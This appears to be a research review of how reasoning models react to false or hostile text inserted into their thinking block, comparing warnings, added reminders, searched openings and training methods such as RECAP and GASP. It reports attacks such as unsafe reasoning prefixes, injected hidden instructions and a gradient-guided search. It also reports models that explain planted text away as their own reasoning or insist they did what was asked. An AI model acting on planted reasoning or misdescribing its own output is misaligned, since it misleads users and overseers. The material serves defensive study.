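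Ou also tried other ways to correct the models. In a small test, telling them that someone had modified them didn't restore the topic. Adding the internal pattern of a self-check failed in all 24 attempts. In a few examples with R1-Qwen-7B, Ou used the same method to insert instructions such as writing in French. When asked "Are you sure?" in the next turn, the model insisted that it had done what the user wanted. Giving a specific correction in that turn instead did restore the output, though the model treated it as the user changing their mind.

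### Why activation edits are an extreme case

These results don't carry over directly to inserted text, because Ou's edit alters the internal state with which the model reads its prompt, leaving it no reliable version of the request to compare anything with. Similarly, the Llama model that Asvin G. and Lindsey tested stopped reporting a prefill once they replaced its stored representation of the question. An inserted prefix alone leaves that representation intact, so the model can compare the prefix with the question.

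In Ou's standard set-up, the edited part of the prompt included the topic named in the warning, so the edit could have affected the warning too. Ou therefore ran a version in which the request and the warning both came before the edited part and stayed unchanged. The model still repeated the false topic for seven of the eight pairs. This suggests that damage to the warning doesn't fully explain the failure, but the failure still depends on a change that ordinary text can't make directly.

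In Ou's comparison with plain text, the false topic was written in the user's request, with no internal edit. When the warning named the original topic, R1-Qwen-7B followed it in six of eight cases. With vaguer warnings, the model wrote about the false topic. A specific warning can therefore work on false text even in a model where it almost never works on an edited internal state. Eight cases from one model is a small sample. The false topic was also in the user's message rather than the thinking block, so an inserted prefix might still be harder to correct.

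The task may also have made recovery harder. A haiku about a quark is as easy to write as one about a cellphone, so writing it doesn't expose the mistake, whereas a false value in a calculation may lead to a contradiction that the model can notice. The scores for the poems come from four small or mid-sized open models on this one task, and Ou leaves open whether larger closed models would behave the same way.

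Milder signs of reconciliation appear with ordinary text. Opus 4.5 sometimes explained an inserted answer as its own overthinking, and GPT-5 often treated injected instructions as a legitimate part of its task. Both models found innocent explanations for text that someone else had planted. But neither had been warned beforehand, so these cases don't show that reconciliation makes warnings fail.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

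Existing studies usually change several features of a warning at once, or change only its strength. A better experiment would keep the inserted text fixed and vary the warning's position, voice and specificity separately.

For instance, researchers could take mathematics problems that a model normally solves and start its thinking with the same false intermediate value each time. The warning could go in the user's message, directly after the inserted text or between the thinking and the answer. It could be in the first person or come from an outside speaker. And it could say that something may be wrong, say that the earlier reasoning contains an error or identify the false line without giving the correct value. This gives 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 combinations. The explanations predict different results:

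| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Weaker control inside the reasoning | The same warning works best just before the answer |
| Not knowing which part is wrong | Identifying the false line helps in every position and voice |
| False text stays in the context | Later warnings recover less, and deleting the text recovers more than any warning |
| The model's own voice | First-person wording works better than outside wording in the same place |
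| Reconciliation | More specific warnings produce more invented explanations but few extra correct answers |

The experiment would need a control that replaces the warning with a neutral sentence of the same length, to test whether any interruption helps. It would also need one that deletes the inserted text before the model continues, to measure how much accuracy could be recovered. The researchers should also test each warning on unaltered reasoning.

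With a standard test, detecting a difference between 50% and 60% accuracy four times out of five would take about 390 answers in each of the two conditions. Using the same problems in both conditions would usually reduce that number.

Comparing GLM-5.2 with OLMo-3.1-32B would provide a further test, because GLM-5.2 controls its reasoning much better. If weak control is the main problem, a warning in the user's message should restore a much larger share of the lost accuracy in GLM-5.2. If both models recover an equally small share, weak control is probably not the main problem.

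## Corrections inside the reasoning and training to recover

Two other defences act inside the thinking block, unlike a warning in the prompt. Developers can add helpful text there or train the model on flawed reasoning until it learns to recover.

### Helpful text in the thinking block

Thinking Intervention, the technique in which a developer adds a reminder to the model's reasoning, needs only a small change to the software that generates the text. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* describes a monitor that runs as the model writes:

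1. The software compares the latest words of the reasoning with a list of triggers, such as the marker that opens the thinking block or a word like "wait".
2. If nothing matches, the model continues as usual.
3. If something matches, the software adds the prepared text, and the model continues from there.

To prepare the added text, another language model restates the user's requirements as a reminder, and a fixed phrase puts the reminder in the first person. For example, if a user asks for an itinerary without commas, the added thought is that the answer should not contain commas.

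The same reminder can go in the prompt, which allows a fairly direct comparison of the two positions. On IFEval, R1-Qwen-32B scored 1.9 points higher with the reminder in its reasoning than in the prompt. The table shows how often four models ignored the hidden instructions in SEP.

| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the reasoning | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
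| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

Adding the text to both the prompt and the reasoning always worked best. Adding it only to the reasoning tied with adding it only to the prompt for R1-Qwen-14B and did worse for QwQ-32B. Adding the text to the reasoning changed scores on the main task by at most 0.73 points.

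In a test on harmful requests, R1-Qwen-32B behaved much the same whether the added text addressed it as "you" or used "I". This is some evidence against the idea that a warning works better in the model's own voice, at least if "own voice" means first-person wording.

The researchers attribute the method's success to attention. While reasoning, the model attended mostly to its earlier reasoning and little to the prompt, so text inside the reasoning block received more attention than a reminder outside it. This evidence is only suggestive, because Ou's edited models attended to the correct topic and still wrote about the false one.

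Only someone who controls generation, as the model's operator or through prefill, can use this defence. An attacker with the same access could add more text after the helpful text. The defence is therefore better suited to protecting against hostile documents, whose authors can't write into the thinking block. SEP resembles that situation, although its hidden instructions are unrelated to the task rather than malicious.

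The main experiments all started from an empty thinking block, so they don't show whether helpful text can overcome a harmful prefix that is already there. The added text works best at the very start, which an inserted prefix would already occupy. Later text may work less well because a model becomes harder to redirect once it has reasoned for a while. The closest evidence on an existing prefix comes from Yang and colleagues' "wait" cue, which helped but recovered less than half of the loss.

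The researchers also tried using a second model to monitor and rewrite the reasoning. This sometimes worked better than fixed text on harmful requests, but required more computation. Unlike an added reminder, such a monitor could delete a bad prefix, though it would first have to detect it.

### Searching for a better opening

A badly chosen opening can make a model much less helpful or accurate. For safety, Thinking Intervention used one sentence in which the model describes itself as helpful, respectful and honest. Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested that sentence in *ThinkPilot*. R1-Qwen-7B's compliance with harmless requests fell from 100% to 34.5%, and Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 70% to 30%. R1-Qwen-32B was much less affected and still complied with 95% of the harmless requests.

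ThinkPilot searches for openings automatically. A language model writes a first set, and the software tries each one on practice questions and keeps the best. GPT-4o then combines the strengths of those openings and writes variants with more or less of a particular behaviour, such as planning or expressing uncertainty. The cycle repeats until it reaches a set limit or target. The final score comes from a separate set of questions.

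On StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, the search lowered R1-Qwen-32B's harmfulness score from 27.0% to 0.7%, compared with 2.5% for the fixed sentence. The model still complied with every harmless request in a separate test. The starting set of openings had little effect on the final score. On IFEval, the search raised weak openings from 73.9%, below the model's normal 75.4%, to 81.5%, and it reached 81.8% when it started from good ones.

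The IFEval comparison probably overstates ThinkPilot's advantage over Thinking Intervention. Li, Lin and colleagues took Thinking Intervention's score for R1-Qwen-32B, 77.1%, from the original paper and compared it with their own baseline of 75.4%, a gain of only 1.7 points. The original paper reported a gain of 6.65 points, which implies a baseline of about 70.5%. Each method gained about 6.5 points over its own baseline.

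The best behaviour depended on the task. On a benchmark of long conversations with several instructions, QwQ-32B scored 35.6% normally, 47.5% with openings that encouraged suitable behaviours and 30.6% with openings that encouraged unsuitable ones. Some behaviours were also harder to control. In R1-Qwen-7B, openings changed the amount of planning as intended more than 80% of the time, but they changed behaviours such as expressing uncertainty as intended only about 50% to 70% of the time. This could limit the use of openings against bad reasoning, because von Recum and colleagues found that recovery seems to depend on doubt.

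ThinkPilot's tests also began with clean reasoning, and the opening can't change once the model has started. But the search doesn't require an empty reasoning block, so researchers could insert a harmful prefix and search for the text that, placed right after it, best restores accuracy.

### Rewarding recovery from unsafe reasoning

Training can make a model recover without any added text. Three methods from 2026 use much the same recipe. The software starts the model's thinking with flawed reasoning, has the model continue several times, and rewards each attempt that ends in a correct or safe answer. In the usual form of this training, the strength of the update for attempt i depends on

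Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean(R)) / std(R)

Rᵢ is the reward for that attempt, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts from the same start. Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely and the others less likely. It changes only how the model continues from the flawed text, so the model doesn't learn to write that text itself. DeepSeek's R1-Zero was not trained on such flawed starts.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied the recipe to safety with a method called RECAP. To measure how much harm a prefix does, they first took the opening 200 words of reasoning from R1-Qwen-1.5B, the least safe of their models, and had other models continue from it on 313 harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 67.8% to 47.6% for R1-Qwen-14B and from 72.2% to 35.1% for R1-Qwen-32B. The larger model was safer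 without the prefix but less safe with it, much as Yang and colleagues found. Good reasoning also carried over. Continuing from 200 words of R1-Qwen-32B's reasoning raised R1-Qwen-7B's share of safe answers from 35.9% to 63.6%.

RECAP's training uses 1,000 harmful requests, 1,000 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and 3,000 mathematics problems. About half of the requests in the first two groups come with a flawed prefix of up to 500 words, and the mathematics problems have no prefixes. For harmful requests, the prefix is unsafe reasoning from R1-Qwen-7B. For harmless ones, it is reasoning that leans towards refusal, taken from an overcautious version of the same model. The model being trained has to reject the prefix in both cases to earn a high reward, so it can't succeed by refusing everything.

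The table shows the share of safe answers to the 313 harmful requests. Ordinary training means reinforcement learning on the same 5,000 prompts without prefixes.

| Model and training | No prefix | Flawed prefix |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B, before training | 57.8% | 45.1% |
| R1-Llama-8B, ordinary training | 96.8% | 79.2% |
| R1-Llama-8B, RECAP | 99.7% | 98.7% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, before training | 68.7% | 49.2% |
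| R1-Qwen-14B, ordinary training | 99.0% | 80.5% |
| R1-Qwen-14B, RECAP | 99.0% | 98.1% |

Ordinary training accounted for most of the improvement on flawed prefixes but left a gap of about 18 points between normal and altered starts, which RECAP reduced to one point. The training and test prefixes came from different models in the R1-Qwen family. In another experiment, Qwen3-4B trained on prefixes from a small Llama model did equally well, so the method doesn't seem to depend on a single source of prefixes.

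RECAP did not reduce normal performance. Ordinary training made R1-Llama-8B more likely to refuse harmless requests, lowering its helpfulness score on them from 90.4% to 78.0%. With RECAP, the score was 91.9%. Both RECAP-trained models did at least as well in mathematics as their ordinarily trained versions. They also resisted disguised harmful requests better when their reasoning had not been altered. On one benchmark of these requests, safe answers rose from 72.9% to 88.8% for R1-Llama-8B and from 77.6% to 91.7% for R1-Qwen-14B.

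When Peng and colleagues used safe reasoning as the prefix, the model did worse than with ordinary training, presumably because it could earn the reward by continuing the reasoning it was given. The model was also less safe when every harmful request had a flawed prefix than when only some did, because it got too little practice at starting safe reasoning on its own.

Peng and colleagues then tried stronger attacks. In one, they replaced all of the model's reasoning, so it had to answer without any of its own. R1-Llama-8B still gave safe answers 98.1% of the time after RECAP training, compared with 70.3% after ordinary training. RECAP had therefore changed how the model writes its answer as well as how it reasons. In another, they put the flawed reasoning back after the model had recovered. After three insertions, safety was 97.4% with RECAP and 69.7% with ordinary training.

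These attacks followed a fixed script. A tougher test used an automated search to find prompt text that would make the reasoning open with agreement, using a model's gradients as a guide. In this test, R1-Llama-8B gave safe answers 88.1% of the time, up from 71.0% with ordinary training. About one attack in eight still worked, so an attacker who can run such a search remains a threat.

RECAP's results concern only safety. Flawed prefixes also lowered mathematics accuracy in models without RECAP training, from 89.8% to 82.8% for R1-Qwen-32B on MATH-500, but Peng and colleagues did not test whether their training prevents this. They leave extending it to mathematics for future work, partly because it is less clear which wrong solutions would be useful for training.

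### Why recovery is slow to learn

On mathematics problems, rewarding only correct answers can teach a model very little at first. Suppose a model recovers from a certain flawed start with probability p, and training samples G attempts. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᴳ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each group has 64 attempts, about 6% of groups contain a success. In the other 94%, every attempt fails and gets the same reward, so no attempt is better than average and the model learns nothing from them. If the chance of success rises to 5%, about 96% of groups contain a success.

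In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a maze. They first trained a simple agent to follow a good route from a normal starting point to a goal. Then they moved the start into a misleading corridor, so the agent had to backtrack through a narrow junction to rejoin the route it knew. The agent received a reward only if it reached the goal in time.

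With this reward alone, the agent wandered in the wrong area for a long time before it found the junction. Even after rejoining the old route, it often failed to follow it because the new training had partly erased what it knew. The researchers then added a second training signal. Whenever the agent got back to the known route, they saved that stretch of movement and trained the agent to imitate it. The agent soon learned the short detour and used its old knowledge for the rest of the way. It could also still reach the goal from the normal start.

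Their method for language models, GASP, adds the same kind of help. The model generates the prefixes itself by playing two roles. The polluter rewrites a short passage of a correct solution, about 10% of the whole, to introduce a plausible error. The agent then continues from the altered passage. The agent is rewarded if it answers correctly, and the polluter is rewarded if the agent answers incorrectly. The roles take turns training, so the errors become harder to resist as the agent improves.

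To supply early successes, the model sees the original and the altered passage side by side and writes a short repair. Training then makes that repair more likely when the model sees only the altered version:

objective = J + λ · log P(repair | question, earlier reasoning, altered passage)

J is the usual objective based on correct answers. The weight λ is at most 0.07 and falls to zero by the end of training.

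The researchers trained four open-weight models, each on problems it could already solve reliably. They tested recovery on GSM8K with errors written by GPT-5, using only questions the model had answered correctly in all four attempts without inserted errors.

| Model | Before training | Self-play without repairs | Repairs by GPT-5 | Repairs by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 12.4% | 34.4% | 52.7% | 95.6% |
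| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 14.3% | 36.7% | 56.0% | 98.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 13.8% | 40.5% | 61.4% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 66.9% | 98.7% |

The model's own repairs worked much better than GPT-5's. The smaller models assigned low probability to GPT-5's wording, so imitating it required larger changes to them, which also did more damage to their accuracy on unrelated questions. Normal accuracy on GSM8K rose for all four models, for instance from 84.9% to 93.7% for Qwen3-8B.

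Rare successes may not fully explain why self-play without repairs did so poorly. If a model recovered 12% of the time on every question, nearly all groups of 64 attempts would contain a success. But the training problems were harder than GSM8K, and an average of 12% could include many questions with almost no recoveries.

The scores before training also look surprisingly low. Phan and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B answered about 63% of GSM8K questions correctly after an inserted arithmetic mistake, compared with 13.8% in this study. R1-Qwen-1.5B's normal accuracy on GSM8K was 58.7%, although another study measured 83.5% for the same model on the harder MATH-500. One possible cause is a tight length limit. During training, the models had at most 1,024 tokens to finish, which is short for reasoning models. If the tests used a similar limit, some of the gain could come from learning to finish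 in time.

The altered passage came at the start of the reasoning or after 25%, 50% or 75% of a correct solution, and the scores combine all four positions. In most cases, the model still had a correct opening to return to, which Li and Goyal found helps a lot. A separate score for the start position would be more informative about inserted prefixes.

Training worked better when the polluter also adapted. On the full GSM8K benchmark, Qwen3-8B recovered 85.7% of the time after normal self-play, but only 40.2% when the polluter never improved. In the final test, GPT-5 did not adapt its errors to the trained models, so the results show resistance to a new source of errors but not to an attacker who keeps searching for weaknesses.

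### Practising on the model's own mistakes

Recoveries can also become more common if training starts from milder errors. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning*, adjusted the difficulty this way, although their main aim was to get more use out of problems that a model had almost mastered. Such problems give little to learn from for the opposite reason, since nearly every attempt succeeds. With rewards of 0 and 1, the standard deviation is

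std(R) = √(p(1 − p))

In this kind of training, each question's influence is proportional to this quantity, which is largest when p is 0.5 and close to zero when p is near 0 or 1.

The researchers had R1-Qwen-1.5B attempt 7,500 mathematics problems 128 times each and found 2,147 that it solved between 121 and 127 times. For each of these, they took one wrong attempt and cut it off at the point from which the model would succeed about half the time. They put the truncated attempt at the start of the thinking block and rewarded correct answers.

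Training on problems with inserted prefixes raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, tested without prefixes, from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without prefixes raised it only to 40.7%. Training on new problems of medium difficulty raised it to 44.0%, so adding prefixes made the old problems about as useful for training as new ones.

Kim and colleagues then tested recovery on 131 MATH-500 questions that every model sometimes got wrong. They gave each model the first 30% of one of its own attempts, either wrong or correct. The second trained version in the table used a method that needed less compute because it cut every wrong attempt in half without measuring the difficulty.

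| Model | No prefix | Wrong prefix | Correct prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50.3% | 38.3% | 70.3% |
| Trained with measured prefixes | 53.4% | 46.9% | 65.5% |
| Trained with half-length prefixes | 52.9% | 49.6% | 65.2% |

Wrong prefixes did less harm after training, but correct ones also helped less. The gap between starting from a correct prefix and starting from a wrong one fell from 32 points to 18.6 or 15.6. The model may mainly have learned to rely less on any early reasoning, without getting much better at telling good reasoning from bad. GASP offers better evidence of improved judgement, because its models also became much better at finding and explaining the first error in a solution.

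Getting better at mathematics did not produce the same resistance. The model trained on medium-difficulty problems had similar overall accuracy, but a wrong prefix lowered its accuracy by 16.9 points, compared with 12.0 points for the untrained model.

A second round of training with new wrong attempts raised average accuracy from 44.5% to 45.0%, which could be due to chance. The second round tested whether the model could keep learning, not whether it could withstand a repeated attack. Kim and colleagues ran no adaptive attack and used only one small model.

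### Compared with a warning

Training changes the model, so the usual recovery share needs a small adjustment. A fair substitute is the fraction of the original loss that disappears:

share of loss removed = 1 − (loss after training / loss before training)

It is better to compare RECAP with the model given ordinary training, because otherwise the figure would include gains from general safety training. For GASP, normal accuracy on the selected questions is close to 100% by design.

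| Defence | Who can use it | Main cost | Share of loss removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the user's message | Anyone who writes the prompt | A few extra words | About 0 |
| Helpful text in the reasoning | Whoever controls generation | A few extra words, plus any search | Unknown, but 0.15 to 0.5 for a "wait" cue |
| RECAP | Whoever can train the model | 32 or 64 A100 GPUs | About 0.95 |
| GASP | Whoever can train the model | Four A100 GPUs for the 8B model | 0.95 to 0.98 |
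| Failure-prefix conditioning | Whoever can train the model | About 240 A100 GPU-hours, plus finding wrong attempts | About 0.5 to 0.7 |

The figures for the warning and the cue come from Yang and colleagues' tests with incorrect and full-length misdirecting thoughts. Warnings have worked much better in other settings, for example when Opus 4.5 only had to return to a stable preference. The compute requirements are also hard to compare, because Peng and colleagues give the number of GPUs but not the running time.

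The last column can't be used to rank the three training methods because their tests differed. Recognising that a request is harmful is a different task from finding a wrong number. GASP used questions that the model could reliably solve, while failure-prefix conditioning used questions that the model often got wrong even without interference. The prefixes in failure-prefix conditioning were also the model's own natural mistakes, which Phan and colleagues found much harder to recover from than inserted ones.

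The gap between training and a general warning is still meaningful. A direct comparison would be fairly easy, since Yang and colleagues tested the same family of models that Peng and colleagues trained. Researchers could insert Yang and colleagues' four kinds of unhelpful thought into a RECAP-trained model's reasoning, with and without the warning. This would also show whether safety training carries over to irrelevant text at the start of the reasoning, which none of the three training studies tested.

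The two defences in the thinking block might also interfere with each other. If training teaches a model to rely less on the start of its reasoning, a developer's helpful opening could become less effective, as correct prefixes did in Kim and colleagues' test. ThinkPilot did lower one safety-trained model's harmfulness score from 19.4% to 1.4%, but that model's training hadn't taught it to reject the start of its own reasoning.

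The largest model in the three training studies had 14 billion parameters. Larger models were often the worst at recovering from text inserted at the start of their reasoning, so they may benefit most from this training, but they also cost the most to train.
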